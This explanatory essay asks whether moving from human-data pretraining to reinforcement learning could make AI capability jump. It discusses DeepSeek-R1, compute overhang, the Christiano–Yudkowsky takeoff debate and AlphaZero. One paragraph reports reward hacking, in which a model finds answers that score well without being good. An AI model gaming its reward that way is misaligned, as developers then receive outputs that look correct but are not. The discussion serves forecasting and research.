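# Could switching from human data to learning from experience cause a sudden jump in AI capability?

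## Learning from human data, learning from experience, and what counts as a jump

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time and gains nearly all its abilities in training. Developers train most such models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of mostly human-written text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. RL has made up a growing share of training since late 2024. Some researchers expect this trend to continue until AI systems learn mainly from the results of their own actions and only a little from examples that people made. Whether such a switch could make AI ability jump, rather than improve at its usual pace, depends on how the two methods work and on what counts as a jump.

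### Pretraining

A model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did. Training aims to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. The next token of a proof or a court opinion is hard to predict without some grasp of mathematics or law, so a model learns a lot about such subjects as it gets good at predicting.

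The chipmaker NVIDIA pretrained the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens of text, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Web pages supplied about half of the tokens in the first and longer phase of NVIDIA's run, and the rest included code, mathematics, academic papers and legal texts. Some of this material is synthetic, meaning that other AI models wrote or rewrote it, so "human data" is a less exact description than it used to be.

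### Reinforcement learning and the reasoning model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on rewards for its own outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a clear published example. DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, coding and logic. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program then checked the answers by comparing the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running the code against a set of tests. A reward computed by an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward.

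The training rule compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If r is an answer's reward, its "advantage" is

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once. If all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. RL can only strengthen what the model already does some of the time, which is one reason pretraining comes first.

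DeepSeek repeated the step 10,400 times, grading about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try alternatives before reaching a conclusion. A language model that has learned through RL to write a long chain of thought before it answers is called a reasoning model. DeepSeek describes the method as "pure reinforcement learning", but this applies only to the training after pretraining, which used no human examples of reasoning. The model was still pretrained on trillions of tokens.

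DeepSeek combined imitation and RL in the version it released, because the model trained only with RL wrote poorly and mixed languages. The released version went through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers, which is still imitation), then RL, then fine-tuning on a selection that included the model's own better answers, then RL again. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, finds that the recipes for Alibaba's Qwen3 models also put imitation before reinforcement. The two 2026 systems above follow the same order and add a final step. For its 2026 system, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each field by fine-tuning and then RL, and then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. NVIDIA took its main model through fine-tuning and RL, then trained it further using more than ten specialist models.

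Developers prefer automatic checks where they exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names these verifiable rewards as one reason this form of RL became central to OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and their successors. The alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict which answers people would prefer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a small coding model, says its developers avoided a reward model because noise in its judgements could have obscured the training signal. DeepSeek ran into a worse problem, reward hacking, in which a model trained for a long time against a reward model may find answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage. Most of what people want from an AI system has no automatic check, so anyone who expects RL to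 improve ability across the board faces a serious question about how far it can work beyond mathematics and code.

The gains from RL also depend on pretraining, even when a developer moves effort from pretraining to RL. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the OctoThinker experiment, in which one RL recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on a Qwen model but failed entirely on one of Meta's Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to the last part of pretraining, which for Qwen contained a lot of worked reasoning. According to the guide, the Qwen model therefore already corrected itself now and then, and RL could amplify that behavior.

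### Compute, orders of magnitude and log-linear returns

Researchers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six FLOP per parameter per token, counting only the parameters active for that token. For NVIDIA's model, with 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. For DeepSeek's larger model, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, it gives about 9.7 × 10^24. The two runs are about the same size, since they differ by less than a factor of two and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

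What does a developer get for more compute? Often the pattern is log-linear returns, where each tenfold increase adds about the same amount to a score:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

If a model scores 40 after 10^24 FLOP and b is 10, it will score 50 after 10^25 and 60 after 10^26. The second gain is as large as the first but takes ten times as much compute. A percentage score cannot follow this line forever, because it cannot exceed 100, but the line often fits well over a middle range.

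Log-linear returns produce steady progress if compute grows by a constant factor each year. On this curve, a developer who multiplies compute by ten every two years gains five points a year. But if the developer finds a way to multiply compute by ten in three months, perhaps because a new method can use machines that are already running (a compute overhang), the same curve gives ten points in three months. Scores can therefore jump within a few months even when the scaling curve is smooth.

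### The claim that human data is running out

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, April 2025) makes the best-known case for a switch. It predicts that AI systems will soon learn mostly from their own experience and will surpass people by doing so. David Silver led much of the work on game-playing AI at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of RL.

They argue that a system that copies people can become competent at many things but is unlikely to become better than people at the most important ones. In mathematics, coding and science, they write, developers have used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will, and progress from human data alone is slowing. Human data also lacks the theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. Further progress therefore needs a source of data that improves as the system does,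 and the system's own attempts at hard tasks are such a source. A stronger system would soon outgrow a fixed procedure for making synthetic data.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, then generated a hundred million more through RL, a thousand times as many. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also point to AlphaZero, which found new strategies in chess and Go.

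All of these successes come from domains where answers can be checked perfectly and with almost no effort. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the older game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They argue that a system which acts in the world will find rewards there, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results, or the measured strength of a new material. These signals exist, but they are slower and noisier than a proof checker, and the essay contains no experiment showing that training on them works at scale. It also gives no measurement to support its statement that progress from human data is "demonstrably slowing". The mathematical part of the argument is by far the best supported.

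The essay also doesn't say how quickly any of this would happen. It predicts new abilities beyond those of any person and describes the transition as imminent, but it also notes that learning from the physical world can go only as fast as physical events do. A drug trial cannot finish overnight, for example, and the essay suggests that this limit may naturally slow progress. A reader could accept the whole essay and still expect gradual progress.

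Both men have since devoted their careers to the idea. Silver's company aims to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games, and investors value it at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton has started a laboratory to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). By contrast, the leading open models are hybrids that add learning from experience to pretraining on 20 or 33 trillion tokens. The boundary is also blurry in principle. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since other people are part of what one experiences.

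### Three things people call a jump

A "jump" can mean a one-time rise in level, after which progress continues at its old pace or slower. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a survey for the research group AI Impacts, describes something like this in the building heights of ancient Egypt. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to go from five metres to thirteen. Pyramids then reached 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

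Another is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Before 1986, no known superconductor (a material that carries electricity without resistance) worked at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, and the record had risen slowly. A new family of materials raised the record to more than 90 degrees in 1987 and around 125 by 1988, and it kept rising. Grace sees this as a new technology bringing a new rate of progress more than a single leap.

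People also say "jump" when they mean progress that is fast but smooth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden breaks. It reviews a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no break in the trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast, continuous one. The difference may matter little to a government with three years to react, but it matters a lot to a forecaster, who can see smooth progress coming by watching the trend.

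A discontinuity is an advance well ahead of the earlier trend, and its size is a number of years:

discontinuity in years = (new score − score the old trend predicted for that date) ÷ old yearly gain

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses the same arithmetic in its example of a quantity that stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year. The trend predicts 610 today. If the real figure is 800, the excess is 190, or 95 years of progress at the old rate.

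Suppose the best score on an invented benchmark was 20 in 2021 and rose by 6 points a year until 2024, and a new training method arrives in 2025. The table shows two possible outcomes, along with a different benchmark that had been rising by 12 points a year throughout. The figures in brackets are years ahead of the trend before 2025.

| Year | Old trend continues | One-time rise in level | Lasting rise in rate | Fast and smooth throughout |
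| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 2022 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 14 |
| 2023 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 26 |
| 2024 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2025 | 44 | 62 (3) | 50 (1) | 50 (0) |
| 2026 | 50 | 68 (3) | 62 (2) | 62 (0) |
| 2027 | 56 | 74 (3) | 74 (3) | 74 (0) |

For the one-time rise, the lead in 2025 is (62 − 44) ÷ 6 = 3 years, and it stays at 3. With a lasting rise in rate, the lead starts at 1 year and grows by a year every year. All three stories reach 74 in 2027, so that year's scores alone cannot distinguish them. The last two have identical scores from 2024 onward and differ only before then.

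The formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, so the result depends heavily on that rate. An excess of 18 points is 3 years of progress on a benchmark that had been rising by 6 points a year, and 36 years on one that had been rising by half a point. Scores on AI benchmarks tend to rise quickly, so even a dramatic result may amount to only a few years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as substantial from ten years and large from a hundred. Those thresholds suit the history of ships and explosives better than a benchmark that may be obsolete after four years.

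A jump also has to be measured against a real earlier trend. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points before it measures one, and calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend. Many AI benchmarks have only two or three earlier results when a new method arrives, and a trend line through so few points can be wrong by years.

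## The argument that a new training method can cause a jump, and the argument for continuity

A developer who can multiply compute by ten within a few months gets a sudden gain even from a smooth scaling curve. People who expect a jump after a change of training method think developers will find themselves in that position. Their argument has three premises:

1. The new method works even when developers spend very little compute on it.
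2. Its results improve at a good rate as they spend more.
3. Developers can quickly move large stocks of compute, software and pretrained models to it.

If all three hold, developers can make gains in months that would have taken years with the old method.

In 2020, Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, made an early version of the argument in *Are We in an AI Overhang?*. He thought people could already build systems orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3, which was then OpenAI's new language model. He expected GPT-3 to set off projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. Companies did scale pretraining enormously, but more slowly than he expected. OpenAI released GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-3.

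The word "overhang" has no agreed meaning, according to *Taboo "compute overhang"*, and some people take it to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The argument about training methods requires only that developers can quickly scale up their largest runs with the new method. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term differently, for a world with enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful system as soon as somebody writes the software.

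### What each premise needs

If a method works at tiny scale and still has room to grow, developers must have had some reason to leave it small. An ingredient may have been missing. RL strengthens only what a model already does some of the time, and in the OctoThinker experiment the same recipe worked on one pretrained model and failed on another. So RL may have had little to offer until pretrained models became good enough, and by then developers owned far more compute than RL had ever used. RL compute started out small next to pretraining compute, which is why people in the industry were excited about scaling it, according to *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*. But "tiny scale" understates the total compute involved, since each of these small RL runs starts from a model that took a huge run to pretrain.

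For returns on RL compute to be good, a tenfold increase has to add roughly as much capability as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and this has to hold over several orders of magnitude before performance reaches a ceiling. The gains also have to extend beyond tasks with verifiable rewards, or only mathematics and code will jump. There is some reason for doubt, because a model that reads 10,000 tokens in pretraining gets a correction at every token, while a model that writes a 10,000-token answer in RL usually gets one reward for all of it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. A few well-aimed corrections could still teach more than many routine ones, so only measured training curves can show how good the returns are.

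Pretrained models are the easiest resource to move from pretraining to RL, because RL starts from a copy of one. Money is also easy to move. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects companies that readily spend billions of dollars on pretraining to spend many more on RL. It also warns that RL needs quite different infrastructure and runs into new bottlenecks. DeepSeek's model, for example, had to write millions of answers, and programs had to check them, before it had anything to learn from. Developers also need many problems with automatic checks, which they cannot divert from pretraining as they can divert chips.

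### Christiano's case for continuity

The best-known argument against sudden jumps concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that AGI will probably arrive gradually, because a slightly worse version is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. He expected the worse version to transform the world too. He counts the arrival as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

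The step in Christiano's argument that matters most for training methods is about money. He reasons that if somebody can raise X dollars to train an AI that could take over the world, then it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that would merely transform the world, and make enormous profits for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long expected a sudden takeoff, went through Christiano's essay passage by passage and then debated it with him in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

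Log-linear returns strengthen the point about money. If X dollars pay for a hundredfold increase in RL compute (two orders of magnitude), half the money pays for a fiftyfold increase, which is 1.7 orders of magnitude and 85% of the gain. A quarter of the money still buys 70% of the gain. A large overhang can therefore last until one developer uses it all only if every other developer has passed up most of the gain at a small part of the price.

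In the 2021 exchange Christiano also said he would expect larger jumps in some conditions. One case is when the first version of a system is already a very big deal on arrival. He thinks first versions usually come somewhat earlier, and he considered Codex, OpenAI's coding model of that year, still too weak to be useful. Another is when few people have spent money on the problem. He attributed the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a move from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and he estimated that jump at a few years of progress.

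Christiano also allowed that a new competitor with a faster rate of improvement can bring very large gains. A new training method is such a competitor. The size of the jump depends on when people switch, and he bets that they will switch while the competitor is still slightly worse than what it replaces. If he is right, the switch will cause a lasting rise in the rate of progress but no sudden jump in capability.

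### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that forerunners always exist, but he denies that a forerunner with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the ability. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, the pile of material was almost critical but of little use. The underlying physics is smooth, yet the reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 further neutrons and grows if it leads to 1.001. He says AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go.

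Yudkowsky's main example is the human brain, which differs little from a chimpanzee's but can do vastly more. Christiano answers that AI developers, unlike evolution, are selecting for usefulness, so their progress in usefulness should be smoother. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still proves that a small change to a design can bring in a very wide range of new abilities at once.

Yudkowsky's answer to the argument about money is more relevant to an overhang. He writes that a slightly worse AI may well exist without producing the exciting result that persuades a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling. Investors can also put a lot of money into a field and miss the most promising approach. The Wright brothers' aircraft was a small project compared with total spending on transport, and no comparable team with a large company's computers was trying to build anything like AlphaGo.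 Yudkowsky takes Christiano's view to imply that nobody can spend $1 billion on the decisive approach before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects a future learning method to break this rule by looking unimportant until shortly before it surpasses everything else.

Yudkowsky added that an AI system may start working only after somebody learns one missing trick, such as batch normalisation, which stabilises the training of neural networks. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects. He thinks it does not happen to the best systems in a field, because their builders have already found the easy improvements.

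The history of RL in language models partly supports both men. Companies spent heavily on pretraining while RL compute stayed small, so a well-funded field can indeed underinvest in something important. But rivals caught up quickly once a result was public. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, so a single developer had little time to use up the overhang alone. Such competition limits one company's lead, but it does not prevent a jump in AI ability as a whole. It may even speed one up, since several companies scale the new method at once.

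The 2021 exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky ended without a bet. Christiano predicted that Codex would start at less than $10 million a year in value and then double every year. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years should surprise him, which makes his view hard to test in advance. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten complained that Christiano's view is hard to refute afterward, because somebody can always find a measure on which a jump looks like a straight line, such as the strength of Go programs inside DeepMind's offices. Both problems shrink if forecasters choose the measure and draw the trend before the new method arrives.

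### AI Impacts' review of the arguments

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews eleven arguments for expecting a jump near AGI and finds none of them convincing, though it leaves the question open. It starts from the rarity of jumps in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends, mostly in areas that looked likely to contain jumps, and found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years. The base rate is disputed. A participant in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* sampled 50 technologies and found big discontinuities much more often than the 5% that others in the debate had cited.

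Several of the eleven arguments involve compute. One is that finding and training an AGI should take far more compute than running it, so whoever succeeds could run a vast number of copies at once. AI Impacts answers that people can easily copy any software, and that the copies normally replace slightly worse software, as when a new audio player replaces an older one. Easy copying may enlarge a jump that has another cause, but AI Impacts finds it hard to see how it could create one.

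This answer does not fully carry over to training. A hundred times more training may produce a better system, not just more copies of the same one. If nobody has yet run the new method at scale, there may be no slightly worse version for it to replace. AI Impacts considers a similar case, in which AI improves disproportionately with more hardware, as hominids perhaps did with bigger brains. It answers that developers should then already be using enormous amounts of hardware, unless the opportunity to get outsized results from it had opened up suddenly. In 2018 the group knew of no particular reason to expect such a sudden opening, short of a discontinuity in something else, such as the discovery of a single key algorithm. A training method that starts to work only once pretrained models are good enough would be another reason to expect one.

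AI Impacts also shows that one measure can jump while another barely changes. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, makers would spend up to almost a hundred times more to build a gun that fast. Bullet speed would jump, but buyers would see little change in value for money. Nuclear weapons may be a real example. They put the energy released per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of trend, with no clear progress in cost-effectiveness. Likewise, a benchmark score could jump after a change of training method while the cost of solving a problem stays close to its earlier trend.

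AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* also looked for overhangs in the past and reported finding none. The study was about pauses in AI development, during which hardware would keep improving, so that developers could afterwards train with much more compute at once. The closest match in the discussion under the LessWrong copy was the land speed record. Its growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time builders first put jet engines, which were developed for aircraft, in cars. This is weak evidence about a field as crowded as AI, because the burst did not last and few people had worked hard on the problem. But as in the overhang argument, progress sped up at once when builders applied a technology developed for another purpose.

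### A toy model

How large a jump could the overhang argument produce? Suppose a model's score has log-linear returns to both kinds of training:

score = a + b × log₁₀(pretraining compute) + s × b × log₁₀(RL compute)

The number s is the relative slope. It is the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute, divided by the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, which is 0.6 orders of magnitude, so the old trend rises by 0.6 × b points a year. Developers then multiply RL compute by 100 within eight months, while pretraining keeps growing as before. RL adds 2 × s × b points, and dividing these by the old yearly gain gives the discontinuity in years:

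lead over the old trend = (2 × s) ÷ 0.6

If a tenfold increase in RL yields as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, the relative slope s is 1 and the lead is about 3.3 years. If it yields a third as much, the lead is about 1.1 years. The lead depends only on s and the two growth factors, because the constant b cancels out.

The hundredfold increase assumes that RL began at about a hundredth of pretraining compute and grew until it matched the pretraining run it started beside. Other starting scales give other leads:

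| RL compute at the start, as a share of pretraining | Increase needed to match it | Lead if s = 1 | Lead if s = 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 10-fold | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| One hundredth | 100-fold | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| One thousandth | 1,000-fold | 5.0 years | 1.7 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 10,000-fold | 6.7 years | 2.2 years |

The largest lead here, 6.7 years, is less than the ten years AI Impacts requires to call a discontinuity substantial, though it is a very long time in AI.

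The model also shows why developers would want to do this. Raising RL compute a hundredfold, from a hundredth of pretraining compute, uses about as much compute as one more pretraining run. Spent on pretraining, that compute would double the run and bring progress forward by only half a year. RL is the better use of that compute as long as s is above about 0.15. But each further unit of RL compute adds less than the one before, and the best split gives RL s times as much compute as pretraining. With s at a third, a developer who wanted the highest score would stop at a 33-fold increase, and the lead would be 0.8 years instead of 1.1.

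The speed of the scale-up does not change the final lead, but it determines whether people would call the result a jump. If developers increase RL compute a hundredfold in eight months, progress during those months is 6 times as fast as before if s is 1, and 2.7 times as fast if s is a third. If they spread the same increase over 40 months, RL compute grows fourfold a year, as pretraining compute does, and progress is only 2 or 1.3 times as fast as before. After a fast scale-up, progress slows to the same 2 or 1.3 times its old pace, because RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute and can grow only as fast as total compute. Progress stays at that pace only while returns to RL hold.

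The old trend may also have been steeper than fourfold growth in compute suggests. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, OpenAI scaled pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and the era of pretraining scaling ran from 2018 to 2023. That is about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, twice the model's figure, and it would halve every lead in the table. Better algorithms also contributed to the old trend, and counting them would shrink the leads further.

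A series of releases could make even a fast scale-up look gradual. Suppose a developer releases four models at two-month intervals, each with about three times the RL compute of the one before. If s is 1, each model gains about 0.8 years on the old trend. Users would see good but unremarkable upgrades, like Christiano's slightly worse versions, but after eight months the latest model would be 3.3 years ahead of that trend.

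## Game-playing systems that passed human champions by self-play

DeepMind has already made the kind of switch that Silver and Sutton recommend, but only in games. Its first AlphaGo program learned from human games and then improved through self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. The next year DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. It started by playing random moves, and after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

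Three days of training is little evidence of a sudden jump unless we know how many chips DeepMind used and how fast Go programs had been improving before.

### The search-and-retrain loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described the method. A neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points on the board, plus a pass). The value is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

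The policy alone can choose a move, but looking ahead gives a better one. AlphaGo Zero looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the averages for every move along the line. At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of

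Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value of the positions found beyond that move, P is the policy's probability for it, and c sets how much the search explores. At first the second term dominates, so the search tries moves with high P. As the search visits a move more often, that term shrinks, and the search keeps returning to the move only if its Q is high.

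Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search visits them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. Dividing by the 1,600 total visits gives new probabilities of 25%, 69% and 6%, so the move that the policy ranked second is now the most likely. The program picks a move using these new probabilities, searches again for the other side's move, and repeats this until the game ends, when the winner scores +1 and the loser −1.

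Training then adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p + a small penalty on large parameters

Here z is the result of the game, v the predicted value, π the search's probability for each move and p the policy's. The first term pulls the value towards the result. The second pulls the policy towards the search, so in the example the second move's probability rises from 30% towards 69%. The next search starts from this better policy and finds even better moves, which the network then learns. This is the best-known case of expert iteration, a loop in which search or repeated sampling finds better answers than the model gives directly, and the model then trains to produce them without that help. Researchers have since tried versions of it on language models.

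AlphaGo Zero learned far more from each attempt than DeepSeek's RL did, because it got a full set of target probabilities at every move. It also always had a success to learn from, since every game has a winner, however badly both sides play.

### Human games against self-play

Silver and colleagues also tested imitation by training a second network of the same design to predict human moves in a large collection of amateur games. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in games it had not seen, better than any earlier program. It was the stronger player at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. On a set of professional games, the self-play network matched the human move less often than the imitation network did (49.0% of positions against 54.3%), but it predicted the winners more accurately.

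AlphaGo Zero discovered standard human corner sequences on its own and later dropped some for variations that nobody had known. It understood ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn these capturing sequences early.

This experiment is good evidence that imitation alone has a lower ceiling than self-play in Go, but weaker evidence about whether human data is a useful starting point, because the imitation network never went on to self-play. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, is a closer comparison. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-written features. DeepMind trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, and it beat Master by 89 games to 11. The match does not isolate the effect of human games, since the two programs also differed in their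 features.

The ratings of the four versions come from a tournament with five seconds a move. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Milestone | Human games in training | Chips used in play | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
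| AlphaGo Master | Won 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes, at the start | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Published October 2017 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Much of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero may have nothing to do with human data. Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same fixed set of self-play games. A newer type of layer added more than 600 points, and merging the separate policy and value networks added about 600 more. Gains from different tests can't simply be added together, but better network design clearly contributed a lot.

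Search during play mattered even more. Without search, the 40-day network rated 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. Five seconds of search per move added more than 2,100 points. This is inference scaling, in which a system performs better because it uses more compute each time it answers. So the 40 days of training produced a superhuman player only when combined with a lot of computation during the game.

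### Hours, days and chip time

In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues described AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They trained a separate copy for each game (shogi is a Japanese relative of chess) with almost identical settings. During training, 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, played the games, and 16 newer ones updated the network.

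Multiplying the hours by the 5,000 chips gives chip time, the time one chip would have needed to do the same work:

| Game | Program to beat | Time to pass it | Chip time to pass it | Full run | Chip time for full run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 2.3 years | 9 hours | 5.1 years |
| Shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | 1.1 years | 12 hours | 6.8 years |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 17 years | 13 days | 178 years |

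AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

AlphaZero played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs. On that machine, chess training would have taken about 15 months and Go training more than 44 years. Chess training took only nine hours mostly because DeepMind could keep so many chips busy at once. Self-play can use many chips because thousands of games can run independently at the same time. But the 700,000 network updates must happen in order, using games played by recent versions of the network, so adding chips can shorten training only up to a point.

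The same holds for the earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, which took about 0.4 seconds to choose each training move. If a typical game lasts 200 moves, the 4.9 million games in its three-day run add up to about 12 years of continuous play, and the 29 million games in its 40-day run add up to more than 70 years.

The time a self-play program takes to pass AlphaGo Lee depends on the set-up. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the first version of the AlphaZero work, that the program passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours and finished its Go training in 34. In the version a year later, these times were 30 hours and 13 days for the same number of training steps, while the chess and shogi times were unchanged. AlphaGo Zero had needed 36 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee.

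Chip time is the better measure of how much compute the method uses, but the overhang argument also depends on how many hours training takes. AlphaZero clearly illustrates that argument. Google had built its TPUs for data centres, not for chess, and DeepMind could use 5,000 of them to train with a new method as soon as it had one that worked. But the training time doesn't include the earlier research, and DeepMind's Go programs had been beating professionals for two years by the time AlphaZero learned chess.

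### Did Go jump?

The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs improved for decades before AlphaGo. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that they took more than 30 years to get from beating human beginners, some time before 1987, to beating the world's best player in 2017. AlphaGo accounted for the last part of that progress.

The last stretch was unusually quick. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* tracks public games between leading programs and people of known strength. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, played three trainee professionals who each gave it an 11-stone head start. It won two games and lost one, which puts it at about 6 kyu, a middling amateur grade. By mid-2015 the best programs were playing at roughly the level of a 6-dan amateur, 11 grades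 higher. That is about 0.63 grades a year. On the same scale a 9-dan professional like Lee Sedol equals a 9-dan amateur, and the old trend predicted about 6.4 dan for March 2016. AlphaGo's lead was therefore at least

(9 − 6.4) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 4 years

If the best programs of 2015 were only 5 dan, AlphaGo was worth about 6 years of progress. This estimate is crude because the ratings come from several national and online systems, and AlphaGo may have been well above 9 dan. Still, it agrees with Christiano's guess of a few years and is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

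Some of the lead came from hardware. In November 2014, leading programs played an event on laptops with two processor cores. Eleven months later, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. computer-go.info lists other causes, including deep neural networks, which Go programmers began trying in late 2014, and money from large companies. Facebook was building a Go program at the same time. Progress had been uneven before. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs, until a new search method let them use the extra power.

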